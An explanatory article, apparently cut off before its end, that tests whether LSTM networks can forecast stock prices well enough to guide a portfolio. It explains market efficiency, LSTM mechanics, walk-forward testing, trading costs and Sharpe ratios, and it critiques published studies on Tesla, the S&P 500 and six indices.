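# Can LSTM Networks Forecast Individual Stock Prices Well Enough to Guide a Portfolio?

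## The forecasting task, the LSTM network and the trading rule

Stock price forecasting is the attempt to predict a share's future price from information already available, most often its own past prices. Its history goes back at least to 1900, when the French mathematician Louis Bachelier proposed that speculative prices follow a random walk, which would make forecasting futile. Researchers have still tried each new statistical tool on the problem, and since about 2017 a popular one has been the long short-term memory network, or LSTM, a neural network that processes a sequence one element at a time and carries a memory forward from each element to the next. *Long Short-Term Memory* (1997), by the computer scientists Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber, introduced the network, which later did well at speech and handwriting recognition. A share's price history is also a sequence, so an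 LSTM seems well suited to forecasting it.

For an LSTM forecast to guide a portfolio, four separate claims have to hold. Papers on the subject tend to run them together.

1. The forecast lies close to the price that later occurs.
2. The forecast beats a trivial one that needs no model, such as the persistence forecast that tomorrow's price will equal today's.
3. A trading rule built on the forecast makes a profit after the costs of trading.
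4. The rule improves the portfolio that the investor would otherwise hold.

Even simple models can produce forecasts that closely track actual prices. In *A Methodologically Rigorous Benchmark of Linear Regression, RNN, and LSTM*, Sitaula and Opitz (2026) fitted five linear models to the daily close of the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large US companies, and the forecasts had a correlation of 0.997 with the actual closes. The persistence forecast still had a smaller typical error, about 53 index points against 55. *StockBot 2.0* (2026), which compares LSTMs with newer Transformer networks, shows that forecast error is not always a good guide to trading results. Its trading rule uses only the predicted direction of the price, so a forecast can be far from the actual price and still trigger the right trade. Some untuned models also traded worse than others with comparable short-term accuracy.

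### Prices, returns and the random walk

A return is the percentage change in a share's price over a period, dividends included. If Pₜ is the price on day t, the one-day return is Rₜ = Pₜ / Pₜ₋₁ − 1, so a move from $200 to $203 is a return of 1.5%. *Deep learning with long short-term memory networks for financial market predictions* (Fischer and Krauss, 2017), which popularised LSTMs for stock forecasting, computes returns from total return indices. These are price series adjusted for dividends and share splits. Without the adjustment, a two-for-one split would look like an overnight loss of 50%.

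Prices can change a lot over the years but rarely move far in a day, while daily returns scatter around a value near zero. Predicting $201 for a share that closed at $200 amounts to predicting a 0.5% return, and only that predicted change can show skill, because the $200 was already known.

The simplest model of that scatter is the random walk, in which each day's return is drawn from one fixed distribution, independently of all earlier returns. Fama (1970), in *Efficient Capital Markets*, gives the standard formal statement, f(rₜ₊₁ | Φₜ) = f(rₜ₊₁), where r is the return, f its probability distribution and Φₜ the information known on day t. Information known today does not change the probabilities for tomorrow's return. A footnote adds that past returns still help an investor estimate the average and spread of future ones, but their order carries no information. An LSTM is designed to use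 that order, so if the random walk held exactly, the network could find nothing that a table of past returns, in any order, would not supply.

Competition among traders should keep share prices close to a random walk. Suppose some pattern in past prices signalled that a share would rise tomorrow. Traders who noticed it would buy today and, as Chicago Booth's *Eugene Fama, Efficient Markets, and the Nobel Prize* describes, bid the price up until it fully reflected the signal. The rise would happen today, and tomorrow's return would again be unpredictable. Fama calls a market efficient when its prices always "fully reflect" the available information, and sorts the tests by the type of information: past prices alone (weak form), everything public (semi-strong form), or what only some investors know (strong form). An LSTM trained on past returns is a weak-form test. Fama also concludes that if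 past prices never imply a negative expected return, no rule that uses them to switch between holding a share, selling it short and keeping cash can have a higher expected profit than buying the share and holding it.

Two decades later, Fama (1991) softened the theory in a second paper titled *Efficient Capital Markets*. The strict version is surely false, he argued, because gathering information and trading on it cost money. A more sensible version holds that prices reflect information up to the point where acting on it would cost more than it earned. Small predictable patterns can therefore survive for decades if they are worth less than the cost of trading on them. Even a profit above that cost would not prove the market inefficient, since it might be the ordinary reward for bearing risk, and estimating that reward requires assuming a model of it. Fama calls this the joint-hypothesis problem.

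In the early tests that Fama reviews, the correlation between one day's return and the next was positive for 23 of the 30 large companies in the Dow Jones Industrial index, and more than two standard errors from zero for 11 of them. But the predictable part made up less than 1% of the variance of an individual share's returns. One percent of the variance corresponds to a correlation of 0.1 between forecast and outcome. If both follow bell curves centred on zero, a forecast that good gets the direction right 1/2 + arcsin(0.1)/π of the time, or about 53%. An accuracy in the low fifties is therefore roughly what to expect from a real daily signal, and a reported accuracy of 80% is a reason to look for a mistake in the test.

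*Cross-Sectional Heterogeneity in LSTM Networks for Financial Time Series* (Döbelt, 2026) reviews a few well-established patterns in stock returns. In short-term reversal, shares that rose strongly over the past week tend to lag over the next one, while those that fell strongly tend to do better. In momentum, which appears over three to twelve months, past winners tend to keep winning. A good part of this effect comes from whole industries rather than single companies. Momentum also breaks down abruptly, and in one long sample, 14 of its 15 worst months came when the market had fallen over the preceding two years. A model that uses daily returns has to fit both effects, which have opposite signs and depend on different stretches of past returns.

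### Recurrent networks and the LSTM cell

A neural network is a formula with many adjustable numbers, its weights. Training software runs the formula on examples with known answers, measures the error, works out how the error would change with a small change in each weight (the gradient), and shifts every weight a little in the direction that reduces the error. An ordinary network takes all its inputs at once. A recurrent network, a design from the 1980s, takes them one step at a time and feeds its own last result back in:

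hₜ = tanh(W xₜ + U hₜ₋₁ + b)

Here xₜ is the input for day t, for instance that day's return. The hidden state hₜ is a short list of numbers that summarises the days so far. W and U are tables of weights and b is a list of constants, and all three are the same every day. The function tanh maps any number to a value between −1 and 1.

The difficulty is in training. For the network to learn that something 60 days ago matters for tomorrow, the error signal has to travel back through 60 applications of the formula, and each one multiplies it by a weight times the slope of the squashing function. If this factor is 0.9, the signal shrinks to 0.9⁶⁰, or about 0.002, of its original size. If it is 1.1, the signal grows about 300-fold. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber show that the signal usually shrinks with the logistic function, an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1. Its slope never exceeds 0.25, so any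 weight smaller than 4 in absolute value gives a factor below 1. Larger starting weights do not help, because the slope then falls towards zero faster than the weight grows. The network therefore adjusts to the last few days and ignores earlier ones.

*On the difficulty of training Recurrent Neural Networks* (Pascanu, Mikolov and Bengio, 2012) proposed a simple fix for exploding gradients called clipping, which scales the gradient down whenever its overall size exceeds a threshold. Döbelt uses a threshold of 2.0. Vanishing gradients are harder to fix because rescaling the whole gradient doesn't restore the small contribution from much earlier time steps.

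Hochreiter and Schmidhuber fixed the multiplying factor at exactly 1. They built a memory unit that feeds into itself with that weight and no squashing, so the error passes back through it unchanged over any number of steps. Such a unit works badly on its own, because one incoming weight would have to both let useful inputs in and keep irrelevant ones out, and one outgoing weight would have to release the stored value on some days and hide it on others. They therefore added gates, small subnetworks that each output a number between 0 and 1, which multiplies the signal passing through the gate. The 1997 cell had an input gate and an output gate. In 2000, Felix Gers, Schmidhuber and Fred Cummins added the forget gate, which lets the cell clear its memory, and that version is now in general use.

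At each step the cell computes six quantities, where σ is the logistic function and ∘ means multiplication element by element:

- Forget gate: fₜ = σ(W_f xₜ + U_f hₜ₋₁ + b_f)
- Input gate: iₜ = σ(W_i xₜ + U_i hₜ₋₁ + b_i)
- Candidate: c̃ₜ = tanh(W_c xₜ + U_c hₜ₋₁ + b_c)
- Memory update: cₜ = fₜ ∘ cₜ₋₁ + iₜ ∘ c̃ₜ
- Output gate: oₜ = σ(W_o xₜ + U_o hₜ₋₁ + b_o)
- Output: hₜ = oₜ ∘ tanh(cₜ)

Suppose a single cell has a memory of 0.5. Given today's return, the cell computes a forget gate of 0.9, an input gate of 0.2 and a candidate of 0.6. It keeps nine-tenths of the old memory, 0.45, and adds a fifth of the candidate, 0.12, so the new memory is 0.57. With an output gate of 0.5, the output is 0.5 × tanh(0.57), or about 0.26. The next day, the cell starts with 0.57 as its memory and uses 0.26 as one of the inputs to its gates.

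The LSTM improves on the plain recurrent network through its memory update. Along the direct path from old memory to new, only the forget gate multiplies the error signal. The signal can still fade. A forget gate of 0.9 gives the same 0.002 after 60 days as before, while one of 0.99 preserves about 55% of the signal over 60 days and 9% over 240. Training can push the gate close to 1 when a long memory reduces the error. It is far from clear that this happens over long stretches of daily returns, and Döbelt cuts the input from the 240 days of Fischer and Krauss to 60, partly because longer sequences make an LSTM harder to train.

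These networks are small by current standards. Fischer and Krauss use a single input and a layer of 25 cells, which has 2,700 weights and constants. A final layer with 52 more turns the 25 outputs from the last day of the sequence into a forecast.

### From a price history to training examples

Training requires many examples, each pairing an input with the correct answer, and researchers create them by sliding a window along the price history. With ten daily returns and a window of five, the first example uses days 1 to 5 to predict day 6, the second uses days 2 to 6 to predict day 7, and so on, for five examples in all. Sitaula and Opitz use a window of 5 days, while Fischer and Krauss use 240, about a trading year. Fischer and Krauss get 760 examples per share from each block of 1,000 days, or some 380,000 across roughly 500 shares. They train on about 255,000 of these, or around 93 for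 each weight. The number of independent observations is far lower, because consecutive windows from one share have 239 of their 240 days in common and shares tend to rise and fall together on any given day.

Researchers rescale the inputs before feeding the windows to the network, because training goes more smoothly when all the inputs have a similar size. They usually subtract the mean and divide by the standard deviation. If the mean daily return is 0.05% and the standard deviation is 2%, a return of −1.95% becomes −1. Both statistics must come from the training period alone, because computing them from the whole sample would give the model information about the future, an error called look-ahead leakage.

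The remaining choice is what to predict. The most obvious target is tomorrow's price. Sitaula and Opitz predict the index level, training their networks to minimise the squared difference between forecast and close. Almost all of the variation in such a target is the slow drift of the level, which yesterday's close already contains. Each LSTM output lies between −1 and 1, so a network with a linear final layer also has a ceiling on the prices it can forecast, and training sets that ceiling according to the prices in the training period. In that study, the training data ended in 2021, with the index near 4,500, and the test ran until the index had passed 6,000.

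Predicting the return removes the drift and most of the apparent success, because a model that always predicts zero does nearly as well as any other.

Fischer and Krauss, like Döbelt, predict a class instead. For each day they find the median return of all the shares in the index. A share belongs to class 1 if its return is at or above the median and to class 0 if it is below. If five shares return −4%, −3%, −2.5%, −1% and 0.5%, the median is −2.5%, and the share that lost 1% belongs to class 1. This target removes the movement of the market as a whole, which is the hardest part to foresee. It also sets the benchmark at 50%, since about half the shares fall into each class every day by construction. However, a share that beats the median by 0.01% gets the same label as one that beats it by 10%.

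A network with this target outputs a probability for each class, and training minimises the cross-entropy. For one example this is −ln(p), where p is the probability the network gave to the class that occurred. A probability of 50% gives a loss of 0.69, while a confident mistake, with 1% on the true class, gives a loss of 4.6. On data this noisy, overconfidence is the main danger. Döbelt reduces it by training towards 0.95 and 0.05 instead of 1 and 0.

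### Testing in date order

A flexible model can memorise its training examples, including their noise, so only its results on later data count as evidence. Researchers therefore split the data into three consecutive periods. They fit the weights on the training period, then use the validation period to choose settings such as the learning rate and when to stop training. They measure out-of-sample results on the test period, which should not influence any of these choices. They split by date because neighbouring windows are nearly identical, so shuffling the examples first would put near-copies of test examples in the training set.

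Sitaula and Opitz train on about 3,840 days up to September 2021, holding back the last tenth for validation, and test on the next 966 days. Fischer and Krauss hold back a fifth of their training examples for validation. They stop training once the validation error has not improved for ten passes through the data, then restore the weights from the best pass. Stopping early keeps the network from going on to memorise noise.

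A single split into training and trading periods tests the model on only one stretch of market history, which may have been unusually favorable. A walk-forward test repeats the split over successive periods. Fischer and Krauss train a network on 750 days (about three years), trade the next 250, then move both periods forward by 250 days and train a new network from scratch, which gives 23 trading periods between 1992 and 2015. Döbelt trains on three calendar years and trades the next one, 27 times, ending in 2024. Each trading day's forecast therefore comes from a network fitted only to earlier days, and the yearly results show whether profit was steady or came from one good decade.

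The two designs differ in how they handle an overlap between training and trading data, which Döbelt treats as leakage. With a 240-day window, the first forecasts of a trading period use returns that also appeared in the training data. The objection seems overstated, because an investor making those forecasts would already have known those returns. The overlap makes the test slightly less independent of the training data, but it doesn't introduce any future information.

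The choice of shares can still introduce information from the future. A study that used today's S&P 500 members to test a rule on prices since 1992 would include only companies that had survived and prospered. Both walk-forward studies avoid this by using historical membership lists to select the companies in the index on the last day of each training period. They keep companies that later dropped out for as long as those companies had a price.

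### Long and short positions and the cost of trading them

An investor with a long position owns a share and gains when its price rises. An investor takes a short position by borrowing a share, selling it, and buying it back later to return it, and gains when the price falls. A long-short portfolio combines the two. Each day Fischer and Krauss rank all the shares by their predicted probability of beating the median, buy the top k and sell the bottom k short, with k equal to 10 in their main results. If the market drops 3% in a day, for example, the ten shares held long might fall by 2.6% and the ten sold short by 3.2%. The portfolio then gains 0.6% for each dollar held long and matching dollar sold short. The market's movement largely cancels out, which is why the median is a sensible target for this kind of portfolio.

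Researchers measure trading costs in basis points (hundredths of one percent) and charge them per half-turn, meaning one purchase or one sale. Opening and closing a position takes two half-turns, so a long-short portfolio that replaces all its holdings daily pays for four half-turns a day for each dollar held on each side, two on the long side and two on the short. At the 5 basis points per half-turn that Fischer and Krauss assume, the cost is 0.20% a day, which is the difference between their reported average daily returns before costs (0.46%) and after costs (0.26%). Over 252 trading days, this adds up to about 50% of the capital on one side.

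Döbelt charges 2 basis points only when a share enters or leaves the portfolio, so a share held for three days incurs two charges instead of six. The justification is that large institutions trading the most liquid US shares pay far less than older academic estimates suggested. That is plausible for a fund that keeps its orders small relative to daily volume, but it is little guide to a private investor's costs. The charge also omits the fee for borrowing shares to sell short.

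A trading rule must be accurate enough to cover its costs. If correct and incorrect picks land the same average distance d from the median, and each position lasts a day, a position with accuracy p earns (2p − 1)d on average and costs 2c, where c is the charge per half-turn. The rule breaks even when p = 1/2 + c/d. When d is 1%, a charge of 5 basis points requires an accuracy of 55%, and a charge of 2 basis points requires 52%. For more volatile shares with a d of 2%, the requirements fall to 52.5% and 51%. At the accuracies that the evidence on daily returns makes plausible, the assumed cost alone can determine whether a backtest, a simulation of the rule on past data, shows a profit.

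### The Sharpe ratio and the rest of the portfolio

An average return means little without the risk taken to earn it. The standard measure that combines the two is the Sharpe ratio, named after the economist William Sharpe:

Sharpe ratio = (average portfolio return − risk-free return) / standard deviation of the portfolio's returns

The risk-free return is what a safe asset, such as a short-term government bond, would have paid. The historical Sharpe ratio, as in CFA Institute's *Sharpe Ratio and the Information Ratio*, uses a portfolio's actual returns instead of expected ones. Researchers annualize a daily ratio by multiplying it by √252, or about 15.9, because over 252 trading days the average return grows 252-fold and the standard deviation only √252-fold, provided that returns on different days are independent. A portfolio with an average return of 0.05% a day above the risk-free rate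 and a daily standard deviation of 1% has an annual Sharpe ratio of about 0.8.

The method of annualising can change the Sharpe ratio a good deal. Döbelt multiplies the daily ratio by √252. Fischer and Krauss compound the daily returns into an annual return and then divide by the annual standard deviation, which inflates the ratio when returns are very high. They report 5.8 before costs and 2.3 after. The √252 method, applied to their daily averages and standard deviation, gives only about 3.5 and 2.0, even without subtracting the risk-free rate. They report 0.35 for the US market as a whole over the same years.

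Whether an investor should add a strategy to existing holdings depends on both the strategy's Sharpe ratio and the correlation ρ between its returns and those of the holdings. Wealth Professional's *The metric's creator says using it to select individual funds isn't enough* quotes Sharpe as saying that the ratio "ought to be used primarily for one's whole portfolio". When an investor splits the risk equally between two holdings with Sharpe ratios S₁ and S₂, the combination has a Sharpe ratio of (S₁ + S₂) / √(2(1 + ρ)). For example, if a market portfolio has a ratio of 0.35 and a strategy has a ratio of 0.30, the combination reaches 0.46 when the two are uncorrelated. When their correlation is 0.9, it reaches only 0.33, which is worse than the market portfolio alone.

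Bailey and López de Prado (2012), in *The Strategy Approval Decision*, work this out for any number of strategies and conclude that no fixed Sharpe ratio can serve as a threshold for approval. An investor is sometimes better off declining a strong strategy that duplicates what the portfolio already contains and accepting a weak one that moves differently. In one of their examples, where the portfolio already holds two strategies, even a candidate that loses money on average is worth adding if its average correlation with those two is below about −0.44, though they note that such strategies are hard to find.

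## Forecasting Tesla's share price and a US index from past prices

The most common kind of study uses several years of daily closing prices for one share or index. It trains a network on the earlier years to predict the next day's close, then reports the forecast errors for the later years. Many of these studies don't compare the network with a persistence forecast, which predicts that the next close will equal the latest one, so they cannot show that the network improves on this trivial method.

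### Measures of forecast error

Let yₜ be the close on day t, ŷₜ the forecast of it made the day before, and eₜ = yₜ − ŷₜ the error, over n test days. Most papers use some of these five measures:

- Mean absolute error: MAE = (1/n) Σ |eₜ|, the average size of a miss in dollars or index points.
- Root mean squared error: RMSE = √((1/n) Σ eₜ²), in the same units, with extra weight on large misses.
- Mean absolute percentage error: MAPE = (100/n) Σ |eₜ / yₜ|, the average miss as a percentage of the price.
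- R-squared: R² = 1 − Σ eₜ² / Σ (yₜ − ȳ)², where ȳ is the average close over the test period. A perfect forecast scores 1, and one that always gives the average close scores 0.
- Directional accuracy: the share of days on which the predicted change, ŷₜ − yₜ₋₁, has the same sign as the actual change, yₜ − yₜ₋₁.

Forecasts that miss by $1, $2 and $6 have an MAE of $3 and an RMSE of $3.70. Some papers report the correlation R between forecasts and closing prices instead of R-squared. R is a more lenient measure, because forecasts that are all exactly $20 too high still have a correlation of 1.

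Suppose a share trades near $200 and its daily returns have a standard deviation of 2%. The persistence forecast uses no model and repeats the previous close, so its error is the day's price move and its RMSE is about $4. If returns follow a bell curve, the average absolute move is about 0.8 of the standard deviation, so the MAPE is about 1.6%. If closes in the test period have a standard deviation of $30, R-squared is 1 − 4²/30², or about 0.98. On a chart, the forecast and price lines would almost overlap.

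The table compares that forecast with a stale one and a mildly skilful one for the same share, assuming the price is close to a random walk.

| Forecast | RMSE | MAPE | R-squared | Directional accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The close from five trading days before the target day | $8.94 | 3.6% | 0.911 | 50% |
| Persistence | $4.00 | 1.6% | 0.982 | none, since it predicts no change |
| Predicted returns with a correlation of 0.1 with actual returns | $3.98 | 1.6% | 0.982 | 53% |

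Using a week-old price as the forecast gives an R-squared above 0.9. A correlation of 0.1 in returns, about the most that Fama's early figures for single shares would support, lowers the RMSE by two cents and leaves R-squared the same to three decimals. Measures of price error therefore give very little information about the part of a forecast that an investor could use, and none unless they are compared with the error of a persistence forecast, which repeats the last known price.

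Zhou, Stern and Laasri (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Stock Transactions*, a Harvard project from 2018, fitted a linear regression to predict Apple's next closing price and counted a forecast as correct if it fell within 2% of the actual price. The regression was correct on 75.52% of test days, but when they zoomed in on the chart, they saw that each forecast was just the current day's price. Persistence, which uses the current price as the forecast, scored 76.56%. They then tried to predict the direction of the next move from the previous three days. Their most flexible model got 92.75% right on the training data but 47.93% on the test data.

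### Tesla's closing price, 2017 to 2024

Tesla's share price is hard to forecast because it swings so much. In *LSTM Network for High-Volatility Stock Price Prediction*, Kesri and Salhi (2026) used its daily closes over 1,984 trading days, from January 2017 to November 2024. Their LSTM takes the last 60 closes as input, passes them through two layers of 50 cells, and predicts the next day's price. They compared it with a plain recurrent network and an ARIMA model.

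ARIMA stands for autoregressive integrated moving average, a family of linear models that the statisticians George Box and Gwilym Jenkins developed in 1970. "Integrated" means that the model works on day-to-day changes instead of price levels. It predicts the next change as a weighted sum of the last few changes (the autoregressive part) and of its own last few errors (the moving-average part). With one term of each kind, the forecast is

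ŷₜ₊₁ = yₜ + c + φ(yₜ − yₜ₋₁) + θeₜ

where c, φ and θ are constants that the researcher estimates from past data. If all three are zero, this is the persistence forecast. For share prices they usually come out small, so an ARIMA forecast is today's close with a slight correction. An LSTM that predicts price levels has no such anchor. It has to learn from examples how to reproduce the latest close, and any inaccuracy in doing so can easily cost more than a faint pattern in the returns could gain.

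| Model | RMSE | MAE | MAPE | Directional accuracy | Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARIMA | $8.30 | $5.76 | 2.58% | 47.62% | 0.44 |
| LSTM | $12.17 | $8.51 | 3.83% | 50.60% | 0.44 |
| Plain recurrent network | $24.42 | $19.46 | 9.60% | 48.51% | 0.16 |

ARIMA's RMSE was 32% lower than the LSTM's, and it was lower in calm and turbulent periods alike. The gap was widest when Tesla's annualised volatility exceeded 70%, at $11.13 against $17.61. (The authors label the model "ARIMA + GARCH", but they fitted GARCH, a model of how volatility rises and falls, separately from the price forecasts.)

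Kesri and Salhi re-estimated ARIMA during the test but describe only one training run for the LSTM. The LSTM's 60-day window presumably still moved forward each day, so its inputs included the latest close even though its weights stayed fixed. Updating probably explains little of the gap between the two models, because the persistence forecast has no weights to update and would likely have done about as well as ARIMA.

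Kesri and Salhi did not run the persistence forecast, but their figures allow a rough check. ARIMA's MAE of $5.76 and MAPE of 2.58% imply an average price of about $223. Its RMSE of $8.30 is then 3.7% of the price per day, or about 59% annualized, which is within the 40–70% range they class as medium volatility for Tesla. ARIMA's typical error was thus about the size of the share's ordinary daily move, as it would be for a model that mostly repeats the last close. The LSTM's RMSE was 1.47 times as large. On a random walk, the error from quoting an old price grows with the square root of its age, so this ratio corresponds to a price about two days old. This agrees with their description of the LSTM forecasts as smoother than the actual prices and slow to follow them.

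The remaining measure is directional accuracy, on which Kesri and Salhi base their case for the LSTM. The three percentages match 170 correct calls in 336 days for the LSTM, 160 for ARIMA and 163 for the plain network. The stated test period, January to November 2024, has only about 224 trading days. Holding back the last fifth of the sample and using 60 days to fill the first window leaves 336 days, and Kesri and Salhi's comments on their chart mention trading days 250 to 300, so the test probably began in mid-2023.

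Over 336 days, the accuracy of random guessing has a standard error of 0.5/√336, or 2.7 percentage points. The LSTM's 50.60% is less than a quarter of a standard error above 50%, and random guessing would get 170 or more days right about 43% of the time. ARIMA's 47.62% is also within one standard error of 50%. Even a model with a true accuracy of 53% would need about 1,100 test days, more than four years, to score two standard errors above 50%. If a share rises on more days than it falls, always predicting a rise would be right more than half the time, so 50% is a lenient benchmark for such a share.

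Kesri and Salhi call the advantage modest and "not statistically dominant", yet still recommend hybrids that would combine ARIMA's price accuracy with the LSTM's ability to predict direction. The evidence gives no reason to think the LSTM has that ability. Its ten extra correct days did not lead to better trading results either. Both models had a Sharpe ratio of 0.44, from a trading rule that the paper does not describe and with no mention of costs. The paper's error figures are also inconsistent. Forecast errors with a mean of about zero and a standard deviation of $16.98 would give an RMSE of about $16.98, but the paper reports $12.17.

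In a larger experiment, Saidd (2026) found a similar result for direction. *A Controlled Comparison of Deep Learning Architectures for Multi-Horizon Financial Forecasting* describes how Saidd trained nine kinds of network, including an LSTM, on hourly prices of share indices, currencies and cryptocurrencies. The networks' average directional accuracy was 50.08%. The data included no individual shares, so the result supports the Tesla finding only indirectly.

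### An R-squared above 0.93

Many papers on single shares draw much more confident conclusions. In *A Long Short-Term Memory (LSTM) Neural Architecture for Presaging Stock Prices*, a 2025 conference paper, Doshi, Ghadge and colleagues presented separate LSTMs for Apple, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Tesla. They used closing prices from 2012 to December 2022 and tested on the last fifth. They cite R-squared scores above 0.93 for most of the shares as evidence that the networks capture short-term and long-term patterns, and they recommend the design for algorithmic trading.

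A forecast that repeated the close from three days before the target day would give the $200 share in the worked example an R-squared above 0.93. The R-squared scores mostly reflect how much each price varied during the test. Dividing the RMSE by √(1 − R²) gives the standard deviation of the test-period closes, which is about $80 for Meta, $57 for Tesla and $5 for Nvidia. Meta has the highest R-squared of the five, 0.988, with an RMSE of $8.88, while Nvidia has the lowest, 0.774, despite having the smallest RMSE, $2.54.

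The Nvidia error is small in dollars but large relative to the share price. The $5 spread makes sense only if prices are adjusted for the company's ten-for-one share split in 2024. On that scale, the share never closed above about $34 during the test period, so an RMSE of $2.54 is at least 7% of the price, or at least roughly double the share's usual daily move. The persistence forecast would have been much more accurate than this network.

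Doshi and colleagues did not run it. They instead compared their errors with those in other papers, for example $14.31 for Tesla against published figures between $12.38 and $26.09. An RMSE in dollars depends on the price level, the volatility of the period and any later share splits, so this comparison cannot show which model forecasts better.

### 720 networks against the persistence forecast

Sitaula and Opitz designed their study of the S&P 500 index around the baseline that these papers lack. Their data run from January 2006 to July 2025, and they tested on the last 966 trading days. The inputs are the latest close, five economic series (expected market volatility, the dollar's exchange value, the federal funds rate, unemployment and consumer sentiment) and three indicators computed from past prices. They tried 24 network designs, half LSTMs and half plain recurrent networks, with one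 to three layers of up to 200 cells each. They chose the training settings for each design on validation data, then trained each design 30 times, for 720 networks in all.

No design had a lower average RMSE than the persistence forecast, whose RMSE was 53.16 index points, or about 1% of the index level. The best design, a three-layer plain recurrent network, averaged 53.97, and the best LSTM, a single layer of 30 cells, averaged 54.06. Larger LSTMs were not reliably better, and the one with 200 cells averaged 56.81.

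The 30 repetitions matter because training starts from random weights, so the same design trained on the same data produces a slightly different network each time. The standard deviation of the RMSE across runs was 0.56 points for the best LSTM design and 7.06 points for one plain network with 150 cells.

Researchers who train a design many times and publish only the best run make this scatter look like skill. If 30 results follow a bell curve, the lowest should fall about two standard deviations below the average. For the best LSTM design that is roughly 52.9, which is better than persistence, even though the design is 0.9 points worse than persistence on average. Something similar happened among the single-layer plain networks, where the best of 180 runs reached 52.99 although none of the six designs averaged below 56. An investor could not have profited from that run, because no one could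 have identified it until the test period was over. Picking the best of many trading strategies after the fact inflates results in the same way.

Testing whether a network beats persistence by a fraction of a point requires repeated runs, because a scatter of half a point between runs can reverse the answer. Saidd found that the random starting point explained at most 0.04% of the variance in forecast error, but that was across nine architectures whose errors differed enormously.

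### The Diebold-Mariano test

One forecast can have a lower RMSE than another by luck, because a few unusual days can dominate the squared errors. The Diebold-Mariano test, which the economists Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano published in 1995, checks for this. For each test day the researcher subtracts one forecast's squared error from the other's:

dₜ = (LSTM error on day t)² − (persistence error on day t)²

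The test statistic is the average of these differences divided by its standard error. If the two forecasts are equally accurate in the long run, the statistic should fall between about −2 and 2 in 95% of cases.

Sitaula and Opitz applied the test to an ensemble that averaged the forecasts of ten LSTMs of their best design. Averaging cancels some of the scatter between runs, and it lowered the RMSE to 53.90. The ensemble's squared error was still higher than that of persistence by an average of 79.5 squared points a day. The test statistic was 1.35 and the p-value was 0.178, meaning that two equally accurate forecasts would show a gap at least this large, in either direction, about 18% of the time. A similar ensemble of the three-layer plain networks had a p-value of 0.250.

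The test therefore doesn't establish that persistence is better than the LSTM ensemble, nor, as Sitaula and Opitz note, that the two are equally good. Dividing the average difference of 79.5 by the test statistic of 1.35 gives a standard error of about 59, so the true average difference could plausibly lie anywhere between −36 and 195 squared points (a 95% confidence interval). The ensemble's long-run RMSE could then be between about 52.8 and 55.0, against 53.16 for persistence.

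An improvement of more than about 0.6% is therefore unlikely. But a signal that explained 1% of the variance of daily returns would cut the RMSE by only 0.5%, to 52.9, which is within the interval. The 966 test days are enough to discredit the large gains that other papers claim for deep learning on this index, but not to rule out the small signal an investor might realistically hope for.

Kesri and Salhi report that the same test clearly favoured ARIMA for Tesla, with a statistic of 4.58 and a p-value below 0.01. The LSTM's average squared error was more than twice ARIMA's, a gap large enough to detect even with a test period of modest length.

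Sitaula and Opitz also attribute the much lower errors in other studies to three practices: measuring forecasts against prices smoothed with wavelets, leaving out the persistence forecast, and reporting the best of many runs. Together, they write, these can turn an honestly measured RMSE of about 55 points into a reported 34, though they did not test this in an experiment. They separately estimate that smoothing lowers the error by 10 to 20 points and picking the best run by 1 to 3, while leaving out the persistence forecast changes no error figure. The 21-point drop is near the top of the combined range of 11 to 23, so it is best read as a rough upper estimate of how much these practices lower the reported error.

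Later work has had only slightly more success against persistence. In *DSTNet*, Bohra and Vishwakarma (2026) forecast seven share indices and gold one, three, five and ten days ahead, which makes 32 combinations. Persistence had a lower error than all nine trained models they compared it with, including an LSTM, in 29 of the 32. Their new network had a lower error than persistence in all 32, by 0.7–0.9% at one day and 3.4–4.5% at ten, but a paired test could not distinguish the one-day advantage from chance. When they used the forecasts to decide how much to invest in each index, they found no evidence of a timing advantage on any of the seven.

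### Why single shares may differ from the index

Sitaula and Opitz leave individual shares to future work, and their index result may not carry over. An index averages the returns of hundreds of companies, so most company news cancels out and the movement common to the whole market remains. Past returns can also behave differently at the two levels. Lo and MacKinlay studied older US data in which successive returns had a weak negative correlation for individual shares but a strong positive one for portfolios. They pointed to lead-lag relations, in which some companies' shares rise today and others follow tomorrow. The portfolio then rises on both days, even though no share's own past would have predicted its move. Since about 2000 the correlation has turned negative for most portfolios too, so the pattern in an index has not been stable over time.

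An LSTM that reads only index data cannot exploit one share's tendency to reverse or another's tendency to lag, because the index averages them together. A test on many shares also has far more data for detecting a weak signal. The index gives one outcome a day, or 966 over the test period, while 500 shares would give about 483,000, though these would be far from independent.

A study of a single share has none of these advantages. ARIMA's typical daily error for Tesla was 3.7% of the price, more than three times the roughly 1% error of persistence for the index, and each day still gave only one outcome. A small but real edge in forecasting Tesla's price could therefore go unnoticed for years, and a lucky run of correct forecasts could just as easily be mistaken for skill.

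## Smoothed prices and leaked information in a 2017 study of six indices

The tests described so far found little or no signal in the past prices of an index. In *A deep learning framework for financial time series*, however, Bao, Yue and Rao (2017) reported that their LSTM trading rule earned an average of between 45% and 64% a year on each of six share indices. Several people have since tried to rebuild the model, and their attempts suggest that its inputs contained information about future prices. The paper omits the detail needed to confirm this or rule it out.

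### Wavelets, autoencoders and an LSTM

The study covers the S&P 500 and the Dow Jones Industrial Average in New York, the Hang Seng in Hong Kong, the Nikkei 225 in Tokyo, the CSI 300 in mainland China and the Nifty 50 in India, from July 2008 to September 2016. The inputs for each day are the index's opening, high, low and closing prices, its trading volume, 12 technical indicators (formulas traders apply to past prices, such as moving averages), the US dollar index and a local interest rate. The data pass through a wavelet transform and a stack of autoencoders before reaching the LSTM.

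A wavelet transform separates a series into a smooth part and details at several time scales. The Haar transform, the simplest kind, takes neighbouring days in pairs. Prices of 100 and 104 have an average of 102, which goes into the smooth part, and a detail of 2, half the difference between them. Subtracting the detail from the average gives back 100, and adding it gives back 104. If the detail is small enough to count as noise, the software drops it, and both prices become 102. A second level pairs up the averages, which smooths the prices over blocks of four days. Bao and colleagues apply a two-level transform twice.

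An autoencoder is a neural network that learns to reproduce its own input. Its middle layer has fewer cells than the input has variables, so the network must compress the input while preserving most of the information. After training, the researcher discards the half that reconstructs the input and keeps the compressed numbers. In a stacked autoencoder, each network after the first compresses the output of the one before it. Bao and colleagues use a stacked autoencoder to reduce between 18 and 25 daily variables to 10. This step uses no forecasting target, and it leaks no information if the autoencoders learn only from the training period.

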